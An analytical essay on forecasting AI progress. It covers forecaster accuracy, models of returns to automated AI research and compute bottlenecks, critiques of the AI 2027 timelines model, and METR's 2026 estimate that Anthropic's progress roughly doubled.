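Forecasters have not always underestimated AI, so their earlier records don't support a rule of simply predicting faster progress. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted dates for 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their answers some years later and judged them "just right" overall. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that forecasters in an AI tournament on Metaculus had been too low on benchmarks but too high on computing power and the number of research papers.

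The recent underestimates also come from one short period, and they have causes in common. Reinforcement learning improved AI at mathematics, coding and using a computer at about the same time. Forecasters who didn't expect that were too low on all three, so their three errors are closer to one error than to three. If $n$ questions have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information on whether someone tends to be too slow as

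$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. With 40 questions and a correlation of 0.5, this is just under two. No number of extra questions can raise it above two, whereas a few questions from a period with different causes would add a lot. Alexander mentions that some experts don't think there is anything strange about the run of underestimates. Correlated errors are one reason they could be right, since even a well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes have a bad year in which most answers miss on the same side.

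In the 2022 tournament, experts gave each of the four AI results between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios as if the questions were independent gives a likelihood ratio of 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But if all four results depended on a single fact, such as how quickly companies would improve language models, the ratio should be only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

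Even a well-earned lead over other forecasters may reflect a fixed habit. If one person always predicts the current trend and another always predicts 50% more than the trend, the second will win on nearly every question when progress speeds up, and will win again the next year if the fast period lasts. The second person would build a consistent record without any information about when progress will be fast. We could tell insight from habit only in a slow period, when only a forecaster with real insight would lower their forecasts.

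Green technology provides a rough version of that test. The experts there were more optimistic than the superforecasters, as the AI experts had been, but this time the optimists were less accurate. This suggests that specialists tend to expect a lot from their own field, and that AI specialists were lucky that theirs sped up. The two groups of experts were presumably different people, so the comparison doesn't prove that any individual is consistently optimistic.

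### From near questions to distant ones

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, has also studied much longer forecasts. In 1988 and 1997 he collected predictions about the next 5, 10 and 25 years, the last of which could not be scored until 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time for predictions about borders, where specialists had no advantage in the short run.

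This is some evidence that forecasters who are accurate on short-term questions are also accurate on long-term questions about the same subject. However, the researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a chance. A country needs years to build a nuclear bomb, and many of the signs an expert would look for in 1988 were still relevant in 2000. Knowledge of how human researchers make progress may become outdated faster once AI does the research.

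Few other long-range forecasts are specified well enough to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives examples of this problem, including a 1980 forecast that world population would grow by 55% from 1975, to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual population in 2000 was about 6.2 billion. Whether the forecast was right depends on how much error is allowed, which nobody had decided in advance.

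For the 2022 tournament, the institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 near-term questions with their beliefs about catastrophe by 2100 and found correlations close to zero. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, which reported the original results, gives the superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 as 0.38% and the AI experts' as 3%. The two groups' accuracy on the near-term questions was nearly equal, so it can't be used to decide between estimates that differ about eightfold.

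This shows only that the more accurate near-term forecasters don't share a view on the risks. Near-term accuracy may still predict long-term accuracy, but nobody can check that until the long-term outcomes are known. A correlation between near-term accuracy and views on the risks would also have been hard to find, because the participants differed so little in accuracy.

Epoch AI found much the same in its analysis of the 2025 survey. People who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, but the two groups' forecasting scores did not differ significantly. Two forecasters can also agree about next year's benchmark results and disagree about what they mean, and then, as with the two models in the worked example, their disagreement can't be settled with benchmark data. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil,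 who expects full automation to take decades, partly because he considers high benchmark scores weaker evidence of progress towards it than Eli Lifland of AI 2027 does.

The forecast of a break is also conditional, since it concerns how much faster progress will be if AI systems come to do most AI research. Forecasters who are good at ordinary questions may not be good at conditional ones. AI forecasters now match the best humans at predicting events such as election results, but Alexander reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. He adds that experts expect AI forecasters to improve gradually at such questions.

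LEAP's researchers sometimes ask what the panel itself will believe at some later date, so that they don't have to wait decades for an answer. This creates a new way to misread the result. Someone who is certain that a quarter of the panel will describe progress as "rapid" would answer 25%, while seeing almost no chance of the panel as a whole choosing that description. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report of one such answer after readers noticed the problem, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*, and titotal wrote a full account of the error.

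### Probabilities for events without precedent

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think some of these numbers shouldn't influence policy at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a probability of extinction from AI can only come from people's judgement. Insurers can count past accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction and no other event is similar enough to count instead. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and society will develop. Narayanan and Kapoor object that putting a number on a judgement makes it look like a measurement, and that success at predicting ordinary events doesn't show that someone can estimate the chance of a unique one.

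The outcome could tell us little about which of the tournament's two groups forecast better. If AI causes human extinction, no one will be left to score the forecasts. If it hasn't by 2100, the median superforecaster will have given that result a probability of 99.62% and the median expert 97%. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.03 in the superforecasters' favour, after a wait of more than seventy years.

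Hickman, who works at Metaculus, replies in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating probabilities makes people accountable, because others can check who has been consistently accurate about AI progress. Hickman sees probabilities as an addition to scenarios and other kinds of planning. Accountability is a good reason to record forecasts of capabilities or revenue, but it doesn't answer the objection about extinction, because there will be no record to check.

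Hickman's argument is stronger when it concerns decisions. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $50 billion if the disaster were otherwise going to happen. It is worth buying if the probability of the disaster is above 2%, which it is by the experts' estimate but not by the superforecasters'. A government that rejects both estimates must still decide whether to buy the precaution, and either choice makes sense only on some view of the probability. If the loss would be $1 trillion instead, the threshold is 0.1%. Both estimates are above that, so the government can act without knowing which group is right. Unreliable estimates can therefore be enough for some decisions, and Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is strongest where the choice depends on the exact figure. Their criticism applies equally to a confident claim that the risk is negligible.

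Forecasts of automated research are easier to check than forecasts of extinction, because many have near dates and substantial probabilities. In August 2026 the AI 2027 forecasters each estimated when AI would be so good at programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, with a 10% chance that it would take beyond April 2030. Lifland's median was January 2030. If there is no such system by the end of April 2030, that will favour Lifland's forecast over Kokotajlo's by nearly five to one. But as Lifland and colleagues point out, the dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown by governments or companies would leave it unclear whose forecast was better.

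## Can a model of automated AI research be tested before research is automated?

Kokotajlo and Lifland get their dates partly from a model in which AI speeds up AI research. Nobody can backtest that feedback as a whole, because AI did little of the research in the years the data cover. But some parts of the model describe long-standing processes, such as how research effort improves software and how companies divide their money between researchers and chips. Anyone with the right records can measure these parts now, much as physicists counted the neutrons from a splitting nucleus before anyone had built a bomb.

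### One equation for software progress

Let $S$ be software efficiency, so that when $S$ doubles, a given result takes half as much computing power. Let $R$ be research effort. Most work on this question borrows an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = \theta\,R^{\lambda}\,S^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of $S$, and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much progress speeds up when more research happens at once, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

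While people do the research, $R$ grows because companies hire staff and buy chips. If $R$ grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of $S$ settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times that rate, where rising effort and rising difficulty cancel out. This ratio is the returns to research, $r$. When $\lambda$ is 1, $r$ is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If effort triples every year, efficiency grows 3.7-fold a year when $r$ is 1.2 and 2.4-fold when $r$ is 0.8. Efficiency follows a straight line on a logarithmic chart in both cases, so $r$ can't be inferred from the steadiness of the growth, but it can be calculated if effort has also been recorded.

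If AI systems do all the research, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers when efficiency doubles, so $R$ rises in proportion to $S$. The growth rate of $S$ is then proportional to $S^{\lambda-\beta}$. This rate rises as software improves if $r$ is above 1 and falls if $r$ is below 1. The next table gives the length of each doubling in months, assuming $\lambda$ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

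| Doubling | $r$ = 1.2 | $r$ = 1 | $r$ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12 | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 10.7 | 12 | 14.3 |
| 3rd | 9.5 | 12 | 17.0 |
| 4th | 8.5 | 12 | 20.2 |
| 5th | 7.6 | 12 | 24.0 |
| 7th | 6.0 | 12 | 33.9 |
| 13th | 3.0 | 12 | 96.0 |

With $r$ at 1.2, infinitely many doublings fit into 110 months. Each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, which is close to the 10% in AI 2027's accelerating curve, although the forecasters applied that figure to time horizons and had other reasons for it. With $r$ at 0.8, the thirteenth doubling alone takes eight years. A modest difference in $r$, a number that describes past research, therefore determines whether progress speeds up without limit or slows down.

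### Estimates of r

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated $r$ for five kinds of software, including SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a logical formula true.

| Field | Central estimate of $r$ | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 (90% range) |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 (90% range) |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 (90% range) |
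| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 (90% range) |
| Stockfish (chess) | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |

For every field except chess, Erdil and colleagues had only an overall rate of improvement, and they measured effort by counting the people who published on the subject. They combined these data with very broad prior guesses about $\lambda$ and $\beta$. Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and that estimate is weakly supported. Another group had found that better algorithms helped SAT solvers at least as much as better hardware did, so Erdil and colleagues assumed that the algorithms had doubled in efficiency every two years, as hardware had.

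The chess program Stockfish has much better records, with 255 measurements of its strength and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. Its efficiency grew by 55% a year and the testing by 23%. Dividing the efficiency growth rate by the testing growth rate gives an $r$ of 2.4, but fitting the equation to the whole series gives 0.83. Dividing the rates works when both quantities have been growing steadily, or when $\lambda$ is large, and neither was true of Stockfish. So in the field with the best data, whether the estimate of $r$ is above or below 1 depends on the method.

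Forecasters use these numbers anyway because they have little else. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a default $r$ of 1.25, taken from Erdil and colleagues' work, with $\lambda$ at 0.4 and $\beta$ at 0.32. Its developers treat $\beta$ as uncertain by roughly a factor of ten.

Even an exact value of $r$ would not determine how fast an explosion would be. Erdil and colleagues note that when effort and efficiency have both grown exponentially, the data determine only the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$. Values of $\lambda = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.32$ fit such a history as well as $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.8$. If the first doubling after full automation takes a year, efficiency becomes infinite after 18.5 years with the smaller pair and after 7.7 years with the larger one. The same problem affects data on the whole US economy, where research effort and productivity have risen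 almost in step. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of those data help distinguish $\lambda$ from $\beta$ about as much as three independent observations would.

Later estimates of $r$ for AI are mostly at or above 1. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central values of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who published an analysis of the same question in 2025, are among the paper's 22 authors. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if $r$ stayed that high after full automation and nothing else got in the way. In the table's column for an $r$ of 1.2, the same rise takes more than eight years, so their much shorter time requires a higher $r$, a faster start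 or both.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates $r$ at about 1. By one well-known estimate, algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year, and AI companies' staff and computing power have grown at roughly the same rate. But other estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5 times a year, for training small models, to 10 times a year, for everything that goes into an AI system. If staff and computing power still triple each year, $r$ would be 0.4 with the lower estimate and 2.1 with the higher one.

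Cunningham and colleagues stress that dividing the growth rates is valid only while growth is steady, which it may no longer be. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than the staff and chip figures suggest. No company publishes what it spends on this kind of AI labour, so outsiders can't correct for it.

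### Can more researchers make up for scarce chips?

So far research effort has risen in proportion to the number of AI researchers. But researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and better software doesn't create more chips. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments, the same kind of quantity that Nordhaus used for computers and workers. The next table shows how much research effort rises when labour grows but the compute for experiments stays fixed, if both start with equal weight.

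| Elasticity | 1.1 times the labour | 10 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.05 | 4.6 | 330 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A 10% increase in labour gives nearly the same result for the first three elasticities, so a company that used AI only for small gains would find it very hard to tell them apart. With a thousand times the labour, the results differ by a factor of up to 165.

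The condition for an explosion also depends on the elasticity. With an elasticity above 1, $r$ must exceed 1, as before. With an elasticity of exactly 1 and equal weights, effort rises only with the square root of labour, so $r$ must exceed 2, and most of the estimates above would be too low. With an elasticity below 1, the fixed supply of chips caps research effort. Software progress could then explode only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, in which case human researchers could set off an explosion without AI.

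Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to infer the elasticity from what AI companies buy. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers, so a company that can easily substitute chips for researchers should buy many more chips per researcher. Whitfill and Wu found this pattern in 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and estimated an elasticity of 2.58.

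Whitfill and Wu then tried a different assumption, that researchers may learn what works in a large model only from experiments on nearly the same scale. As the largest models grow, each such experiment needs more chips, so a company has to buy more of them just to run as many experiments as before. When Whitfill and Wu added the size of each company's training runs to the calculation to account for this, the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The same 27 observations therefore support an explosion under the original assumption but practically rule it out under the new one.

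Neither version is clearly better. If raw computing power were the right measure, adding the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, but it changed it completely. However, the version with near-frontier experiments relies on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they relied on a news report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Using the wrong fraction would not matter if the true fraction stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that the result could be badly wrong if it changed.

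Even with better records, the estimate would be hard to apply to automated research. Throughout those years, chips became more plentiful relative to researchers. Automation would do the opposite, giving companies a vast supply of research labour for each chip left over for experiments. To use the estimate there, we have to assume that the elasticity stays the same whichever way the ratio of chips to researchers moves, and however far. That assumption keeps the formula simple, but no one has observed that it holds.

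Research on scaling laws offers mixed evidence on whether small experiments are enough. Marin's small models predicted the loss of a much larger one very accurately, but Kaplan and colleagues' small models gave a misleading recipe for large ones. Chan and colleagues regard the question as open, and add that more research might itself produce better methods of extrapolation.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest testing a model of automated AI research directly, by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Because that would be expensive, they propose asking managers instead how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A company could run the full experiment today with AI labour in place of people, which would extend the evidence towards automated research.

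People may also remain a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which leaves experiments aside, models research as many tasks that must all be done, some of which only people can do. In this model, better technology makes AI labour cheaper and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Cheaper AI labour helps little once the human tasks are holding up the research. In the Amdahl's law example, cutting the human share from a fifth to a tenth would double the maximum speed-up. A forecaster therefore needs to know how fast that share will shrink, but data from a period when people did nearly everything contain almost no information about this.

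### How much research does a better model add?

One alternative to estimating every bottleneck is to measure how much more research a company gets done when its models improve. Cunningham and colleagues combine this with $r$ to find when progress would keep speeding up with no growth in staff or chips. In Epoch AI's data, a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If $r$ is 1, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

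The best available comparison suggests a smaller effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers. By April 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very probably overestimated their gain, and that research effort rises less than the speed of the tasks AI helps with. If labour and experiments have equal weight and an elasticity of 1, four times the labour doubles research effort, and the gain falls to about 4% per point.

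But these figures are averages over more than a year, and the effect has probably been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the effect would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on $r$. If $r$ is 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues cite, the threshold falls to about 8%, below the unadjusted figure of 9%. The calculation is useful for identifying what to measure, but its result that feedback is strengthening and not yet self-sustaining could change with any of those measurements.

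### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up

Ajeya Cotra ran a similar calculation in the other direction. METR had concluded that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as before. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in that study, estimates from this figure that the researchers must be working roughly ten times faster.

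Capability depends on training compute as well as software, and AI labour speeds up only the software. If software had supplied half of earlier progress, it would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If it had supplied two thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra gives the same range, 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's contribution to it are uncertain.

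She next assumes that labour and experiments matter equally and have an elasticity of substitution of 1. Research output then rises with the square root of labour, so she squares the range of 2 to 3 and gets 4 to 9. Finally, she raises the estimate to about 10, with "substantially more or less" plausible, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce is growing no faster than before, so AI has to contribute more and more to maintain the new pace.

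Most of the required speed-up of labour comes from the squaring, which results entirely from the assumption about labour and experiments. The next table shows the speed-up required under other assumptions, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

| Labour and experiments | To double software progress | To triple it |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity 2.58, equal weights | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| Elasticity 1, equal weights (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
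| Elasticity 1, labour has a third of the weight | 8 | 27 |
| Elasticity 0.5, equal weights | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

The allowance for harder ideas is just as sensitive. Suppose software efficiency had been tripling every year, and $r$ and $\lambda$ are both 1. After six months at double the old pace, software is 1.7 times as efficient as it would have been, and ideas are 1.7 times as hard to find. To sustain the doubled pace, research effort must rise by the same factor, which requires three times as much labour, raising it from 4 to 12. At triple the old pace, the labour required would rise from 9 to 81 over six months. With $r$ at 2, the final figures are 7 and 27 instead of 12 and 81.

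Cotra notes that the estimate of about 10 agrees surprisingly well with the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report. The agreement is weak support, because staff have probably overestimated their gains before and other reasonable assumptions give anything from 3 to 80. She compares a tenfold speed-up to every researcher living through ten days for each day outside. That is worth far more than ten times the staff, because a larger team duplicates work and has to wait for its own results. If AI labour behaves more like a larger team, $\lambda$ is below 1 and the company needs even more AI labour.

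An observed acceleration can still rule out some bottlenecks, at least up to the level of automation that produced it. If Anthropic's software progress really has doubled because of AI labour, then labour and experiments must be easier to substitute for each other than the bottom row of the table assumes.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

The AI 2027 forecasters used a simulation to estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do any programming job at an AI company much faster and more cheaply than the company's best engineer. The simpler of their two methods started with METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete with 80% reliability. That horizon was 15 minutes, and the method extrapolated its growth until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. Nikola Jurkovic, one of the forecasters, put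 the required horizon at a month and a half, and Lifland put it at ten years.

Most of the simulated futures used either an exponential curve or the accelerating curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The forecasters then added a growing speed-up from AI doing research to both. titotal objected that this made even the "exponential" curve accelerate, and that the other curve now accelerated for two separate reasons.

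The accelerating curve becomes infinite after the same number of months whatever the initial horizon. A Reddit user showed how odd this was by changing the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which still gave a median date of 2035 for a superhuman coder. The forecasters replied that a lower initial horizon should come with a longer first doubling, because how easily AI doubles its horizon depends on how capable it already is. That reply is consistent, but it means the forecast depends heavily on the present doubling time and on the 10% by which each doubling is shorter than the last. In the original version, the forecasters attached no uncertainty to the 10%.

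When titotal ran the simulation backwards, the accelerating curve missed METR's earlier measurements badly, and the exponential came closer. Fixing the bug in the research multiplier made the accelerating curve fit the same measurements better than the exponential. The ranking therefore depended on how much AI was assumed to have helped researchers in years when it hardly helped them at all.

The forecasters preferred their other method, "benchmarks and gaps", which relied even less on past trends. It began with the date when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The published explanation described fitting an S-shaped curve to past scores, with a ceiling that the forecasters had chosen. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the curve had already nearly reached it. But the code never used this curve. It used date ranges that the forecasters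 each entered by hand and said the curve had informed. The simulation then extended the time horizon for about 18 months and added further gaps, such as the step to large and complicated projects, which totalled about two years at the forecasters' central estimates. titotal objected that these gaps are guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet, with no good way to check them.

The feedback made a large difference to the forecast date, although running the model on past data could not test how strong the feedback would be later. In Lifland's version of this method, removing the speed-up from AI research moved the median date four years later.

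The forecasters accepted some of the criticism and paid titotal $500 for finding errors. After all the corrections, including some from another critic and a few of their own, Lifland's median under the simpler method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters consider revisions this large normal in a young field, and argue that the alternative to a flawed model is intuition with no model. titotal thinks a complicated model with little evidence behind it can be worse than a simple one, because the extra parts give a false impression of rigour. The RE-Bench step is an example, since it added a chart but no information. Still, running the model back to 2022 exposed an error, which supports the forecasters' argument because an intuition can't be tested that way.

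### What the AI Futures Model changed

In December 2025 the same group replaced this simulation with the AI Futures Model. Its main milestone is the automated coder, a system that a company would keep if it had to choose between that system and its human programmers. The model ties the time horizon to effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, rather than directly to the date, so the horizon would grow more slowly if companies bought fewer chips. A website lets anyone change the assumptions and see the effect, which answers titotal's complaint that the group had explored too few of the paths its old model could take. The group removed the RE-Bench step but kept the accelerating curve, and in the median case each doubling of the horizon is now 8% easier than the last.

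By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had become unhappy with the time horizon as a guide. They weren't sure which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about the shape of the curve. They added two other ways to set the required effective compute, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers. All three methods gave similar dates. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs, and all three methods feed into the same model of research.

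A simplified version of the programming method shows which inputs matter. It assumes that the gain from AI, measured as the speed-up minus 1, doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that programmers worked twice as fast with AI, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. Going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. If the present speed-up were only 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards, the date would be May 2029. With the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported, it would be September 2027.

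Companies could settle that part of the disagreement with a good experiment, and they could measure the doubling time by repeating it. No experiment on current systems can check the value of 20, and the full model's median for the same quantity is 32. But changing 20 to 32 delays the date by only about three and a half months, whereas choosing between horizons of a month and a half and ten years changes the forecast by years. Lifland and colleagues have based the forecast on quantities that people can measure sooner, which is an improvement even if the new dates turn out to be no more accurate.

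They also changed what happens after automation. In the August version, a company has to train a model before it benefits from better software, which makes very fast explosions less likely. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, and that there is no direct evidence on how far companies could work around this delay.

### Returns beyond the range of the record

Past data can determine $r$ only for the conditions in which people have done research. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI matches human experts at today's running costs, a single company's chips could support the equivalent of millions of researchers. $r$ may not be the same at that scale.

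Cunningham and colleagues describe how a real acceleration could stop. Suppose a training run has two parts that cost the same, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that part a thousand times cheaper cuts the total cost by only about half, so overall efficiency about doubles. Some improvements also have a ceiling. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, using the chip more fully can gain at most a factor of two. In either case progress would speed up at first and then slow down, so early measurements of $r$ would be misleading about later progress even though they were accurate when taken.

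Past estimates of efficiency also come from years in which training compute kept growing. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much algorithmic progress helps mainly large models. Cunningham and colleagues sketch an extreme version, in which better algorithms raise capability only if there is enough training compute to use them. An explosion driven by software alone would then stall, however high $r$ had been. But researchers may have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected models to get larger, in which case they would look for different methods if they stopped getting more chips. This is Lucas's problem again, since the measured relation depends on what researchers expected at the time.

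The equation gives some idea of how far each forecast extends beyond the record. With $\lambda$ at 1 and $r$ at 1.4, the pace of progress doubles after an 11-fold gain in efficiency and rises tenfold after a gain of about 3,000-fold. With $r$ at 1.2, the required gains are 64-fold and a millionfold. By one measure in Cunningham and colleagues' work, the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2 rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. A forecast that automation will double the pace therefore depends on the old returns persisting through a smaller gain than the one already observed. A forecast of a tenfold acceleration depends on them persisting through a larger gain than that, with AI systems doing the work that people did before.

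## Does the acceleration measured in 2026 test the forecasts?

In November 2026 METR reported that one AI company's pace of progress had already about doubled, probably in large part because of AI. Data from such a period could distinguish a constant-trend model from a feedback model, as the readings for year 7 usually did in the two-model example. The real measurements are less decisive, because they are noisier and something other than AI may have raised the pace.

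### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

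The team measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded overall that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

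The 95% interval doesn't include uncertainty about how to analyse the scores, and other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for this result. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier results, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025.

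Most of the evidence behind the 80% is not public. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to test a feedback model. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to combine it.

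Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In a public report in August, it wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from July's models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The agreement between the two estimates only modestly supports either, because both depend on Anthropic's data.

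### How the forecasts did

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, infer from METR's report that the AI-attributable acceleration is 1.7, meaning that AI's own contribution has made progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. (Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI gives $2^{0.8} = 1.74$ if the causes multiply, or 1.8 if they add.) In the group's previous update, published in August, less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of 1.7 or more in November 2026.

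Other forecasters also expected less. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback.) Mowshowitz thinks people should have been less surprised, because Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier.

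The original AI 2027 scenario came closer to the 2026 measurement than its authors' newer model did. They calculate that an acceleration of 1.7 is five months ahead of the scenario, although progress on this measure was behind the scenario at the end of 2025. They had lowered their estimate of the speed-up after seeing data from 2025, which made their forecast for 2026 worse.

In its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR objected that Anthropic's argument missed the chance of a substantial acceleration before AI fully automated research. These forecasts underrated the same possibility, though METR gave no number for it. Anthropic had also relied on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

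The measured AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7 was improbable under the AI Futures Model, but it still favours that model over one in which AI contributes nothing to research, because under that assumption the acceleration would be impossible. The result also favours a model with earlier or stronger feedback over the AI Futures Model.

How badly the forecasts failed also depends on the measurement. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration on a multiplicative scale, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies an AI contribution of 1.2 to 2.4. The figure of 1.4 for all developers implies about 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range. So a modest correction to METR's estimate would make some of these bad forecasts reasonable.

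### Filtering a model that failed

Lifland and colleagues kept the model, including its distributions for uncertain quantities such as how strongly AI speeds up research. Each simulation draws its own values from those distributions, and the team discarded simulations that didn't match the acceleration inferred from METR's report. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, fewer than 4% of simulated futures reach 1.7 by November.

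They used the remaining simulations to estimate when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. This is roughly when a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also made several simpler forecasts of the same milestone.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
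| AI's research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
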